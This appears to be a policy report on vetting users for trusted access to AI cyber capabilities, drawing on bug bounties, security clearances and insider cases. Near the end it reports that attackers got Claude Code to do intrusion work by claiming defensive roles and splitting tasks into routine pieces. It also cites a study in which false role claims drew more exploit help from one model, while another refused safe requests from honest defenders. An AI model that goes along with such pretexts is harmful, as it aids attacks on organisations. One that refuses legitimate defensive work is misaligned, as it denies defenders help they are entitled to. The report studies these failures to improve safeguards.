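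The platforms can therefore tolerate mistakes and learn from them. Maya's three bad reports wasted some of their recipients' time, and HackerOne lowered her score. If an AI operator admits strangers on the same terms, it might not find out that one of them is dishonest until that person attacks a hospital.

The platforms also get better evidence than AI operators do. On a bounty, the company that owns the target receives the report, tests the finding and can complain if the researcher went too far. Synack knows which customer each test is for and records the traffic. But a member of an AI access program can ask for an exploit against a test copy of a mail server, save the code, and run it later against a stranger's server from another machine. The operator would have a record of the request but not of the attack, and the victim would have no reason to contact the operator.

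A good bounty record gives an AI operator useful evidence that an applicant is competent and has behaved well toward companies that agreed to testing. It is weaker evidence of how the applicant will behave when the target's owner isn't expecting a report.

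## Government security clearances

A bug bounty record covers only one part of a person's conduct. Before the US government gives someone access to classified information, it looks at their debts, drug use, foreign relatives and past crimes. Millions of people have gone through this process, and the government publishes the rules it uses to judge applicants.

### Eligibility, need to know and access

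Three conditions have to hold before an employee can properly read a secret document:

- **Eligibility:** the government has judged the person trustworthy. This is what people usually mean by a clearance.
- **Need to know:** the person's current work requires this particular information.
- **Access:** the person has a working login, badge or key.

Under a 1995 executive order, whoever holds classified information must decide whether another person needs it for authorized government work. A cleared engineer who designs submarine engines, for example, does not need the names of informants in Moscow. People can also remain eligible after their access ends. The Defense Department counts eligible people who have access separately from those who don't, and its figures include some who have left their jobs.

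AI companies tend to merge decisions about eligibility and need. Anthropic treated Glasswing members' eligibility as enough for access to its least restricted tier, without asking whether they needed it. OpenAI's users turn on Daybreak themselves, so nobody else considers whether the task requires it.

### From the questionnaire to a decision

A government agency or contractor has to sponsor anyone who applies for a clearance. The applicant then fills in a long questionnaire about past homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and arrests. Investigators compare the answers with official records and, for higher-level clearances, interview the applicant and people who know them.

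An official called an adjudicator then decides the case under the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines*, which took effect in 2017. The thirteen guidelines cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behavior, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, criminal conduct, handling of protected information, outside activities and use of information technology. Each lists facts that raise a concern and facts that can reduce it.

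The adjudicator weighs all of this together, an approach the government calls the whole-person concept. The factors include how serious the conduct was, how long ago it happened, how old the person was, why they did it and whether they are likely to do it again. If any doubt remains, the adjudicator counts it against the applicant.

The adjudicator can also approve someone with a warning, or on conditions such as extra monitoring, restricted access or regular financial statements. These options suit an applicant whose record has one specific problem that the agency can manage.

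### An old hacking conviction and foreign relatives

Suppose Elena, a 33-year-old US citizen, has tested networks professionally for ten years. At 19 she used a stolen password to enter her university's grading system and changed a friend's mark. She pleaded guilty and completed two years of probation. Her father and brother live in Brazil, and she calls them every week.

Elena's offense falls under the guideline on information technology, which lists unauthorized entry into a system and unauthorized changes to its data. She can't use the exception for accidents, or the one for minor misuse meant to help an organization work more efficiently. Her best argument is that 14 years have passed and nothing similar is likely to happen again.

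The same offense counts against Elena under the guideline on criminal conduct, but the guideline also considers evidence of rehabilitation. She finished her probation, stayed out of trouble and built a good employment record. If she had received a sentence of more than a year and served at least a year of it, a federal law would bar her from the most sensitive categories of information unless the agency granted a waiver.

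Her relatives matter under the guideline on foreign influence only if they create a heightened risk that someone could pressure or manipulate her. Weekly calls are too frequent to count as casual contact, but the adjudicator can also consider which country the relatives live in, what they do there and how strong her ties to the United States are. If her brother worked for a state telecom company in a country known for spying on Americans, she might lose the case even if her own conduct were the same.

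She could damage her case most by leaving the conviction off the form. Deliberate omission is a separate concern under the guideline on personal conduct, and the lie would be recent, while the offense dates from her teens. She could reduce the harm by correcting the form promptly, before an investigator confronted her.

If Elena is honest, an adjudicator would probably approve her. A check limited to the past seven years, like HackerOne Clear's, would not find her conviction. The clearance process is more intrusive, but it gives her a chance to show that she has changed.

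### How long a decision takes

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out most of the government's background investigations. ClearanceJobs reported its September 2026 averages for contractors' employees seeking a first clearance:

| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 days | 20 days |
| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
| Adjudication | 117 days | 126 days |
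| Total | 197 days | 243 days |

Adjudication now takes longer than the investigation, partly because DCSA worked through a backlog of investigations and sent a surge of finished cases to its adjudicators. At a Senate Intelligence Committee hearing (2024), a speaker recalled when a Top Secret clearance took about two years.

Such comparisons are rough because the government used to leave out the slowest tenth of cases. The Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting reform, gives averages by both methods for April to June 2026 in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). Investigations for high-risk positions, including those that require Top Secret clearances, took 67 days by the old method and 82 days with every case included. GAO, Congress's audit office, also found in *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) that more than 60% of the 2024 clearance data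 it reviewed were inaccurate or incomplete.

About 80% of new workers start on a preliminary decision, before the final one is made, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). That figure covers the roughly half of agencies that submitted data. The preliminary decision is based on a clean form, fingerprints and a few of the most informative checks. An AI operator could similarly give applicants low-tier access while it finishes the slower checks for a higher tier.

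### From periodic reinvestigation to continuous vetting

The government used to reinvestigate people with security clearances only every five years or so. Someone arrested a month after passing could therefore go almost five years before the next investigation, unless they or someone else reported the arrest.

Continuous vetting runs automated checks of official records and alerts security staff when something new appears. One source is Rap Back, an FBI service that keeps a person's fingerprints on file and reports later arrests. In February, DCSA began extending it to more contractors' employees (DCSA, 2026). In May, DCSA announced that contractors' employees no longer needed periodic reinvestigations (DCSA, 2026). They still have to update their questionnaires every five years, which gives the government information that may not appear in any database.

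By the end of June 2026, 78% of the government's vetted workforce was in continuous vetting, up from 74% three months earlier. The government had already enrolled people in national security positions, so most of the recent growth came from other positions of public trust. It aims to enroll the rest of the workforce by September 2028. Contractors' employees make up about a quarter of those enrolled through DCSA. Jamison (2026), in *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*, reported 948,000 enrolled contractor employees, while ClearanceJobs reported 984,000 from the same meeting. One of the two figures probably has two digits swapped.

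The checks do find new information. *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, a trade blog's analysis of the official charts, calculates about 1.13 alerts per 100 people in the last quarter of 2025, counting only alerts about previously unreported matters. At that rate, a program with 5,000 users would have about 57 new alerts to investigate each quarter.

Most alerts are probably minor. Jamison reports that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) handled more than 500,000 in a quarter and rated 92% of them low risk, 6% medium and 2% high. Its reviews took 13 days on average. DCSA's chart covers a much larger workforce but shows fewer than 180,000 alerts in any quarter, so DHS must define an alert more broadly.

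The council's quarterly reports don't count how many alerts ended in a suspension or revocation, so they don't show how many dangerous people the system caught. DCSA's queue of alerts needing a follow-up investigation tripled from 9,000 to 27,000 between April and June.

The delays also affect people who may have done nothing wrong. Many employees with an open alert keep working, but they can't move to a new contract or program until someone resolves the alert. Contractors complain that DCSA gives them no reliable timetable. They also want DCSA to involve their security officers earlier, since those officers usually know how to reach the employee.

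### How the government takes a clearance away

When security staff learn something worrying about a cleared person, the adjudicator considers whether to suspend the clearance pending a final decision. The guidelines favor people who reported the problem themselves, answered questions truthfully and took steps to fix it. This gives an employee with gambling debts, for example, a reason to report them before an automated check finds them.

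Before revoking a contractor employee's clearance, the government must send a statement of reasons listing the facts it relies on and the guidelines they fall under. The employee can answer each allegation in writing and ask for a hearing before an administrative judge, with witnesses and cross-examination. Either side can then appeal to a board.

The Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, which is independent of DCSA, reviews the draft statements. Its director told NISPPAC (2026), an advisory committee of officials and contractors, that the office had reviewed 1,024 of them in a year and rejected 90 as factually or legally inaccurate. Without that review, about one in 11 of the employees concerned could have faced a faulty accusation. He also reported that 98% of applications and reinvestigations end in approval, a figure that excludes people who never applied because they expected to fail.

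Contractors' employees gained these protections after Greene v. McElroy (1959). The government had revoked an aeronautical engineer's clearance, effectively barring him from his profession, without letting him confront the witnesses against him. The Supreme Court ruled for him because neither Congress nor the president had explicitly authorized that procedure. Military personnel and the Defense Department's civilian employees still have weaker protections, which the department is working to strengthen.

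The courts offer little help to someone who fails this process. In 1983 the Navy denied a clearance to Thomas Egan, a laborer at a submarine repair facility who had a criminal record and a past drinking problem. According to the Federal Circuit's *Thomas E. Egan, Petitioner, v. Department of the Navy, Respondent* (1986), Egan replied that he had paid his debt to society and had not had a problem with alcohol for more than three years. His supervisors supported him. The Navy answered that he had not sufficiently explained or refuted its reasons, and he lost his job.

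Egan appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which reviews the firing of federal employees. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board could not review the substance of a clearance decision. The Court considered it obvious that "no one has a 'right' to a security clearance", since granting one is discretionary.

The scope of that ruling is disputed. *Judicial Interpretations of Egan* (Fisher, 2009), written for the Law Library of Congress, argues that the case was originally about what Congress had allowed the board to review, and that officials often cite it to support much broader presidential powers. Courts still apply the ruling. Bloomberg Law's *Former DHS Worker's Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied* (2026) reports that in April an appeals court upheld the dismissal of a lawsuit by a man who said DHS had stalled his clearance in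 retaliation for discrimination claims.

The government treats a clearance as discretionary but still gives people reasons, a chance to reply and usually some form of appeal. An AI company with discretion over access can do the same.

A decision to revoke eligibility also has to reach the people who control building and computer access. In September 2026, DHS's inspector general reported that dozens of immigration employees had stayed in sensitive positions despite security concerns (Newhouse, 2026, *Dozens of federal immigration employees stayed in sensitive positions despite security concerns*). DHS disputed that they had worked for years without appropriate vetting. Bureaucracy Times' *The Denial Was Final. The Removal Had No Owner* (2026) reports that some had been denied a clearance, and that the agency's policy didn't specify who should remove them.

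An earlier audit of the same department found a similar problem with access cards. The Intercept (2022) reported that some staff left out revocation dates because entering them made reports so large that the software slowed down. Without those dates, the auditors couldn't tell whether the department had revoked cards promptly, or at all.

### What clearances did not prevent

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency with a Top Secret clearance, copied a large number of secret documents and gave them to journalists. He had worked as a system administrator, a job that can require control over a computer system but rarely requires reading its files. Snowden said he wanted to expose surveillance he considered unlawful, and a federal appeals court later found that the agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records had been illegal.

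Questions about debts, drugs and foreign relatives were unlikely to reveal that motive, which can also develop after someone receives a clearance. After the leak, the agency began requiring two administrators to work together on some sensitive tasks, which limits what one person can do, whatever their motive.

Jack Teixeira's case is better documented. He was a computer specialist in the Massachusetts Air National Guard who received his Top Secret clearance in June 2021, at 19. The Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023) cites an FBI assessment that he was posting classified information on Discord, a chat service, by February 2022. His colleagues had several chances to stop him:

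- **July or August 2022:** someone saw him reading intelligence that he didn't need for his work. His supervisor heard about it, but nobody made a written record.
- **15 September:** a colleague saw him copying intelligence onto a sticky note. He was told to shred it, but nobody checked what it contained or whether he did.
- **25 October:** he asked unusually detailed questions at a briefing, and his superiors ordered him to stop researching intelligence.
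- **30 January 2023:** a colleague caught him reading it again. Security officials received only a heavily watered-down account.

The FBI arrested him in April 2023. The inspector general concluded that three people had intentionally failed to report what they knew, and that a proper report from any of them could have shortened the leak by several months. Some in the unit feared security officials would "overreact". The Air Force disciplined 15 people, from a staff sergeant to a colonel, according to Nextgov's *USAF cracks down on 'need to know' violations* (2023).

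Teixeira needed access to the network to maintain it, but he didn't need to read the intelligence stored there. Many people in his unit assumed that a clearance and a login entitled someone to read anything they could find. The unit encouraged its computer staff to attend weekly intelligence briefings so that they would understand why their work mattered. At night he had little supervision, and no controls prevented him from printing large numbers of documents.

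His background check had also turned up some negative information. The adjudicators approved him anyway and, as was routine, didn't pass the details to his unit. The inspector general thought the unit might have acted faster if it had known. But sharing such details more widely could harm people over allegations they never got to answer. Federal News Network describes the same dispute over sharing the government's insider-threat information with contractors. Agencies want employees to be able to appeal if someone uses that information against them.

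These are two failures among millions of cleared people, and nobody knows how many spies the process has caught or discouraged. But in both cases, tighter limits on what a trusted person could read or copy would probably have helped more than a longer questionnaire.

### What a private company cannot copy

The government can send people to prison for breaking its rules. Lying on the questionnaire is a federal crime, and Teixeira received a 15-year sentence in 2024 for the leak. An AI company can close a member's account, sue them or report a suspected crime to the police. If a member breaks the company's terms without breaking the law, for example by lending a colleague a login, the company can usually do little more than end the contract and claim damages.

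A company also can't see most of the government's records. It can pay for a search of public court records, but it has no general right to monitor arrests through Rap Back or to consult counterintelligence files. The government helps Anthropic vet only its top access tier, which isn't open to individuals.

An AI company could accept an existing clearance as evidence of trustworthiness. That would help few solo researchers, since they have no sponsor, and few foreign researchers, since the US government grants clearances almost exclusively to its own citizens. Most companies also have no direct way to check whether a clearance is still valid.

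## Four cases of insiders misusing trusted access

The insiders in the four cases below misused reports of unpatched flaws, working exploits, professional hacking skill and a restricted AI model. These are closer to what an AI operator has to protect than the government secrets Snowden and Teixeira took. In each case the misuse began with someone who had a legitimate job in the industry, although the evidence for this in the last case comes from press reports.

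### A HackerOne employee who resold researchers' reports

HackerOne hired the employee in April 2022 to triage reports for many of its customers, which meant reading researchers' submissions and checking whether each flaw was real. The company had run background, criminal and reference checks, but they "did not screen out the threat actor", according to its incident report, quoted in TechTarget's *HackerOne incident raises concerns for insider threats*.

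The HackerOne employee read private reports, then contacted the affected companies outside the platform under the handle "rzlr", presented the flaws as new discoveries and asked for a bounty. Dark Reading's *HackerOne Employee Fired for Stealing and Selling Bug Reports for Personal Gain* reports that the employee contacted seven customers this way. The employee also used a fake researcher account on HackerOne to collect bounties for a handful of reports.

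The earliest contact with a known date came on 9 May, five weeks into the job, when someone approached the software company Sage about a flaw, Sage told The Stack. Sage sent the person to HackerOne, where the report turned out to duplicate an older one by another researcher, so Sage paid nothing.

On 22 June a customer called HackerOne about an intimidating message describing a flaw that a researcher had already reported. The customer gave detailed reasons for doubting that two people had found the flaw independently, although this often happens. HackerOne's investigators considered a break-in and a configuration error, then checked which employees had opened the disputed reports and found that only one had opened all of them. They identified the suspect within 11 hours, and within 24 hours they had cut off the employee's access and locked the laptop.

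The employee had had access for 80 days when HackerOne locked their accounts. The company interviewed them the next day and fired them on 30 June. Curt Franklin, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told TechTarget that HackerOne was right to lock the accounts before accusing anyone, because a suspect who hears of an inquiry can destroy evidence.

Payment and network records added to the evidence from the access records. Security Affairs' *Unfaithful HackerOne employee steals bug reports to claim additional bounties* quotes HackerOne as saying that payment providers traced a bounty to an account that benefited the employee. Network traffic also linked the fake researcher account to the employee's main one. A Twitter account using the rzlr handle said HackerOne had made "baseless claims". All the published evidence comes from HackerOne, but the access, payment and network records all pointed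 to the same person, which makes the denial hard to believe.

HackerOne found no sign that the employee had used the flaws for anything except collecting bounties, and the original researchers kept their payments. The company said it would decide with its lawyers whether to refer the matter to the police.

### A Trenchant manager who oversaw the hunt for himself

Trenchant, a unit of the US defense contractor L3Harris, makes exploits for the US government and its close allies. Peter Williams had worked there, or at a company that became part of it, since at least 2016. Before that he worked at Australia's signals intelligence agency. Zetter Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* reports that he helped vet products for classified networks there. The US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty* describes his employer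 as a "cleared" contractor but doesn't specify Williams's own clearance.

Trenchant kept its tools on a network with no internet connection. Williams had "super user" access to the network, which let him see all its data, activity and logs. Zetter Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025), which draws on the facts he admitted in court, reports that he copied tools onto a portable drive at the Washington and Sydney offices, moved them to a personal computer, and removed anything that identified him or the company. He then sent them to a Russian broker, signing the contracts as "John Taylor".

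The first contract was worth about $240,000 and a later one $2 million. The broker also paid for support after the sale, because an exploit can stop working when the target's maker updates its software. The US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Peter Williams* (2025) charged Williams with stealing seven trade secrets between April 2022 and June 2025 and passing on an eighth that summer.

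The thefts had been going on for two and a half years when anyone at Trenchant learned of them, and they continued for months afterward:

- **October 2024:** The FBI told Trenchant that a foreign broker had some of its code. Trenchant opened an inquiry and put Williams, whom it had just made general manager, in charge of the investigator.
- **November 2024:** The company gave the FBI its findings. It had found no breach of the secure network, apart from a former employee who had gone online from a device that was supposed to stay offline. The FBI began its own investigation.
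- **February 2025:** Williams suspended a developer over a video call, saying the company suspected him of working for another firm. Trenchant later fired him. Colleagues told him that the real suspicion was theft of exploits for the Chrome browser.
- **June 2025:** Williams sold the eighth tool for $500,000.
- **2 July 2025:** He told FBI agents that a thief would most likely have copied the code onto a phone or an external drive.
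- **6 August 2025:** The agents confronted him with their evidence, and he confessed to doing exactly that.

The developer denies taking anything and says he worked only on iPhone exploits, with no access to any for Chrome. With a record of who could open the Chrome tools, investigators could have checked that claim, but Williams oversaw the inquiry and had good reason not to look. Prosecutors said he stood by while a subordinate was blamed for what Williams had done.

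In February 2026 a judge sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. He also forfeited $1.3 million, about what he had received under contracts worth up to $4 million. Zetter Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold Zero Days to Russian Buyer Ordered to Pay* reports that the court later awarded his former employers another $10 million. Prosecutors had asked for $35 million, Williams's own estimate of the value of just two of the tools.

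Williams's lawyer argued that the tools were unclassified commercial products and that Williams had chosen the ones least likely to cause harm. But Williams kept selling after he recognized his own code in use by a South Korean broker, when he knew that either the buyer was reselling the tools or its customers were passing them around. Zetter Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* reports that when the US Treasury sanctioned the buyer, the Russian firm Operation Zero, officials said it had resold tools to at least one unauthorized user.

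### Incident responders who joined a ransomware gang

Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The BlackCat gang's developers maintained its ransomware, while affiliates chose the targets, carried out the attacks and split the ransoms with the developers. In 2023 three Americans who worked in computer security became affiliates.

Two of them, according to CyberScoop, were Ryan Goldberg, who managed incident response at the security company Sygnia, and Kevin Martin, who negotiated with ransomware gangs for victims at DigitalMint. The third, Angelo Martino, was also a negotiator at DigitalMint.

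The US Department of Justice's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced* dates the attacks to between April and December 2023. The attackers agreed to give BlackCat's administrators 20% of any ransom. One victim paid about $1.2 million, which left roughly $320,000 for each of the three attackers after the administrators' share. Their targets included medical and engineering firms, and they caused a leak of patient data from a doctor's office.

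The department accuses Goldberg and Martin of exploiting their professional knowledge. It doesn't allege that they used their employers' systems or attacked their employers' clients. The US Department of Justice's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced* describes how Martino, by contrast, sold BlackCat the negotiating positions of five victims he was supposed to be helping. If a victim was willing to pay $2 million but opened with an offer of $500,000, for example, the gang would know to refuse the lower offer.

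Neither announcement explains what checks the three men had passed or how investigators first identified them. The FBI seized several BlackCat websites in December 2023, which may have exposed some affiliates, but the department doesn't make that connection.

Goldberg tried to flee, and the FBI tracked him through ten countries. He and Martin pleaded guilty in December 2025, and each received a four-year prison sentence in spring 2026. Martino received a 70-month sentence in July 2026, and the authorities seized $10 million of his assets, including a food truck and a fishing boat.

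### A contractor's access to Mythos Preview

Far less is certain about the Discord group that reportedly got into Mythos Preview, because Anthropic confirmed little. In April 2026 the company said it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" through a vendor's systems (Reuters, *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports*, 2026). It also said it had found no evidence of any effect on its own core systems (The Next Web, *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*). Anthropic did not confirm in either statement that the group used the model.

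Everything else comes from Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), including the group's two weeks of access from launch day and the help it got from a member who worked for a contractor. The article relied on documents and on one person who feared reprisal. The checks the contractor had passed aren't public.

Bloomberg's source also provided screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). The demonstration is the best evidence that the access was real, since screenshots are easy to fake. It doesn't support the source's other claim, that the group never used the model for hacking, which could be verified only with the group's full history of requests.

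### What an entry check could have caught

| Case | Entry check that might have stopped it | Record that would have shown it | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackerOne employee | None known | Which employee opened each resold report | A customer |
| Williams | None likely | Copying from the secure network to a portable drive | The FBI, as far as the public record shows |
| Goldberg, Martin and Martino | Not known | Ransom payments, and Martino's messages to the gang | Not public |
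| Mythos Preview group | Possibly a check on the contractor's staff | Use of the model by people who were not approved | A person who spoke to Bloomberg |

HackerOne could have limited the damage by assigning new staff only a few customers for their first three months, so that the employee had fewer reports to resell. But this works only against impatient people, and Williams had been with his own employer for at least five years before his first sale.

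Continuous vetting like the government's might not have caught Williams either. He was paid in cryptocurrency, which he laundered before moving it to his bank accounts. He bought cars, expensive holidays and a $1.5 million house. But he also earned more than $775,000 from Trenchant in 2024, so a $300,000 down payment on the house wouldn't have alarmed many investigators.

Williams told the court that he had suffered from depression and anxiety since 2020, and his family described severe stress. Offering help to people with those symptoms is a better response than restricting their access, and it doesn't require the employer to guess who will steal. Suppose a program has 10,000 users, of whom 1,000 are depressed and ten are thieves, and five of the thieves are depressed. Removing everyone with depression would stop five thieves but shut out 995 honest people, and others would learn to hide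 their illness.

Goldberg is the hardest case for an AI operator. The usual argument for giving exploits to defenders is that incident responders need them, and he managed incident responders at an established firm. If he had applied to a vetted-access program in early 2023, his job would have counted strongly in his favor. Martino's employer hired Martin after the conspiracy had begun. The Justice Department doesn't say when Martin joined the conspiracy, so he may have been honest when the firm checked him.

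Checks on members could not have stopped the Mythos group, because nobody in the group had applied for membership. Limiting the contractor's login to what the contractor needed for the job might have stopped them.

### Who noticed, and what the records added

In at least two of the four cases, the first warning came from outside the organization, and the Mythos case looks like a third. Anthropic's statement refers to a report of access, which suggests that the company learned of the access from the journalists or their source. Anthropic may have already seen something in its own records and chosen not to mention it.

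Outsiders could notice the misuse because the insiders brought what they had taken to people who might recognize it. The HackerOne employee made this especially easy by selling reports to companies that already had them. Andrew Braunberg, another Omdia analyst, told TechTarget that an employee who fed early reports to attackers might have been harder to catch.

Internal records were much more useful once someone knew what to look for. Suppose 50 analysts each open a random tenth of a platform's reports. If someone resells one report, about five analysts will have opened it. If someone resells five, the chance that any innocent analyst opened all five is about 1 in 2,000. Real analysts don't choose at random, since those who serve the same customer read the same reports. Investigators would therefore still need other evidence, such as HackerOne's payment trail.

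HackerOne identified a suspect within 11 hours of a tip. At Trenchant, ten months passed between the FBI's warning and the confession. The comparison is a little unfair, because HackerOne only had to decide whether to suspend someone, while the FBI was building a criminal case. Copying files from an isolated network may also have left fewer traces than opening reports in a database. But Trenchant's own inquiry finished in about a month and missed the culprit, who was supervising it and could see every log it might have used.

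An AI operator will probably get fewer tips, because the victim of an AI-written exploit has no reason to contact it. Its own monitoring therefore matters more than these cases suggest.

### Why the known cases are a skewed sample

The four cases can show that screening isn't sufficient, but they can't show how much it prevents, because they include only people who got past whatever checks there were. If checks reject 90 of 100 dishonest job applicants, all the cases will come from the other ten, and the checks will look useless even though they work very well.

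The sample also includes only insiders who were discovered. People who steal carefully, sell to one discreet buyer and then stop may never appear in it, so the known cases probably overstate how greedy and careless insiders are. If the broker had not passed Williams's tools on, the FBI might have had nothing to warn Trenchant about, and he might have stayed hidden too.

The public record is also biased toward cases that outsiders found. A company whose monitoring catches an employee on the first day can dismiss that person without telling anyone, but keeping the case private is much harder once customers have complained or a journalist has called. HackerOne says it has a policy of disclosing its security incidents, but many employers have no such policy, so monitoring may catch a larger share of insiders than the public record suggests.

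Even without these problems, four cases would be too few to estimate a reliable rate of insider misuse. They are more useful for testing particular controls. Trenchant's experience is enough to show that nobody should supervise an inquiry in which they could be a suspect, even if such cases are extremely rare.

### The risk from the operator's own staff

The HackerOne case most closely matches a danger inside the AI companies themselves. To catch misuse, an operator needs people who can read members' conversations with the model. Those conversations may contain a member's private code, an unpatched flaw, and a working exploit for it. Such a conversation can be more useful to an attacker than a bounty report, which may prove only that the flaw exists.

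A dishonest reviewer at the operator might see the findings of hundreds of companies, while a dishonest employee at a member company might see only that company's. So few of Anthropic's findings have been fixed that anyone on its staff who could copy the unfixed ones would have plenty to sell without using the model. Williams got $240,000 for a single tool in his first contract, an amount that could easily exceed a reviewer's annual pay.

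This creates a conflict with monitoring. Keeping more records about members improves an operator's chance of catching a dishonest one, but also gives its own staff more to steal. Zero data retention removes most of what staff could steal, along with evidence that investigators would need. Automated screening that shows human reviewers only the suspicious requests is a reasonable compromise, although those requests are likely to include the most dangerous exploits.

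HackerOne's response shows how difficult it is to control staff who need the data. According to Slashdot's *How Bug Bounty Platform HackerOne Handled Its Own 'Internal Threat' Actor*, the company planned to hire more people to work on insider threats, improve the software that spots unusual access to reports, and isolate data so that one person could do less damage. But its founder and chief technology officer, Alex Rice, said the access in this case had been "central to the individual's daily job responsibilities". Monitoring for unusual access is unlikely to catch an analyst who misuses reports they open as a routine part of the job.

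Isolation is therefore the more promising of HackerOne's changes. If reviewers can open only the cases assigned to them, a dishonest one can steal less. A leak also has fewer suspects, only three if three people can read a given member's findings. But isolation can slow the response when a member's account starts attacking a hospital, because all three might be asleep. An operator could let an on-call reviewer open any record in an emergency, as long as someone else reviews each use the next morning.

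An operator could also plant a false report, describing a nonexistent flaw in a cooperating company's product, where one reviewer will see it. If a stranger then offers the flaw to the company, the operator knows to investigate that reviewer first. This would probably have worked on the HackerOne employee, who resold reports to the companies concerned. It would be less effective against someone with Williams's skill, who could test a flaw before selling it.

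When a member's finding leaks, the operator will suspect the member's staff first, and it has an interest in their being at fault. A small consultancy could lose its access because of a theft by one of the operator's own reviewers, much as a Trenchant developer lost his job. Before blaming the member, the operator should check which of its own employees and contractors opened the finding. It should give that check to someone who had no access to the finding and doesn't report to anyone who did.

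## Choosing members

The admission checks in the earlier cases give evidence about seven things: who applicants are, whom they work for, how skilled they are, how they have behaved, why they need the capability, whether they have permission to test their targets, and how hard it would be to steal their accounts. Even good evidence about one of these often doesn't help a program judge another.

| What the check shows | Examples | What it can prevent | What it misses |
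|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Government ID at OpenAI, Anthropic and HackerOne | Joining under an invented name, or easily rejoining after a ban | Stolen identities, and accomplices who lend their own |
| Affiliation | Business checks at OpenAI and Anthropic, a sponsor for a clearance | False claims to work for a real company | Shell companies, and dishonest staff at real ones |
| Skill | Synack's hacking contest, Anthropic's list of testing certificates, HackerOne's impact score | Some accidents | Skilled criminals |
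| Honest record | A year of public fixes for linux-distros, HackerOne's signal score, clearance investigations | Entry by known offenders, and quick infiltration | First offenses, and people who change later |
| Need | Working protections for MAPP, public proof of using Xen, tasks blocked in Anthropic's lower tiers | Extra logins that could leak | Misuse by people with a real need |
| Authorization | The owner's invitation on a bounty platform, a confirmation at Anthropic, a contract term at OpenAI | Honest mistakes about scope | Targets that a member picks after joining |
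| Account security | Physical keys at OpenAI, phishing-resistant logins at Anthropic | Most account theft | Misuse by the account's owner |

None of these checks shows what a member will do next. Ryan Goldberg, the incident response manager who joined a ransomware gang, might have passed all seven in early 2023.

Programs probably give skill too much weight. An attacker who passes a skill test is more dangerous than one who fails it, so a skill certificate shouldn't make up for doubts about an applicant's honesty. Skill helps prevent accidents, but not all of them. OpenAI's own staff, for example, were running the test in which its models broke into Hugging Face.

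An applicant's need for access deserves more weight than it usually gets. An AI operator could ask every applicant what a higher tier would let them do that they can't do already, adapting George Dunlap's question about the French response team.

Each requirement should address a problem that the others leave open, because every added check can turn away more honest applicants. If each of the seven checks wrongly rejected 5% of honest applicants, and the errors were independent, about 30% would fail at least one.

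### Why a stated role is weak evidence

In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The attackers, whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese state, used Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) explains that the attackers told Claude they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and that it was helping with defensive tests. They also split the attack into small tasks that each looked routine. Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, and a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

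Telling the story took the attackers no effort, and little in their requests contradicted it, because they relied mostly on open-source tools that real penetration testers use, such as network scanners and password crackers. Anthropic eventually noticed the sustained activity, which peaked at several operations a second, and spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign.

A program that required proof would have made this harder, because the group would have needed a registered company, a contact person with ID and some evidence of past work. A state agency can produce all of that, but doing so takes time and gives a reviewer more to check.

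*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested how newer models respond to a claimed role. For each of 50 programs with known flaws, the researchers asked the models to explain a flaw, write a proof of concept, and write an exploit. They then repeated the requests with one of four introductions, in which the user claimed to be a student with a lab assignment, a security engineer reproducing a reported flaw, a penetration tester with a client's written authorization, or someone running a benchmark. They classed 73 of the 150 requests as safe and 77 as risky.

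Three of the five models barely changed their behavior. The other two changed in opposite ways:

- **GPT-5.6 Terra** refused 42 of the 77 risky requests when it had no introduction. With one, it refused between 16 and 39, depending on the introduction.
- **Claude Opus 5.5** refused every risky request either way. But it helped with 39 of the 73 safe requests when it had no introduction, and with only 27 to 37 when it had one.

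An attacker could therefore get more help from GPT-5.6 Terra by lying about his job, while a defender who truthfully described hers could get less help from Opus 5.5. The researchers ran each request only once, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences, but it is unlikely to explain a drop from 42 refusals to 16.

The result for Opus 5.5 may come from the filters around the model. In the main experiment, which covered ten models and used no introductions, filters and automatic switches to another model accounted for 99.5% of refusals by the closed models. An honest explanation could easily trigger a filter that reacts to words like "penetration test".

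Operators should still ask applicants what they do, because the answer gives a reviewer something to check. But it shouldn't count in the applicant's favor until someone else has confirmed it. If an applicant names a client, for example, the reviewer should call the number on the client's own website, not the one on the application.

### What a stolen identity gets past

Proof of identity is better than a claim, but attackers can get that too. From about 2021 to October 2024, a group working with North Koreans used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get remote technology jobs at more than 100 US companies, many of them in the Fortune 500. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* describes how they misled employers about three things:

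- **Identity:** the workers applied under the names of real people.
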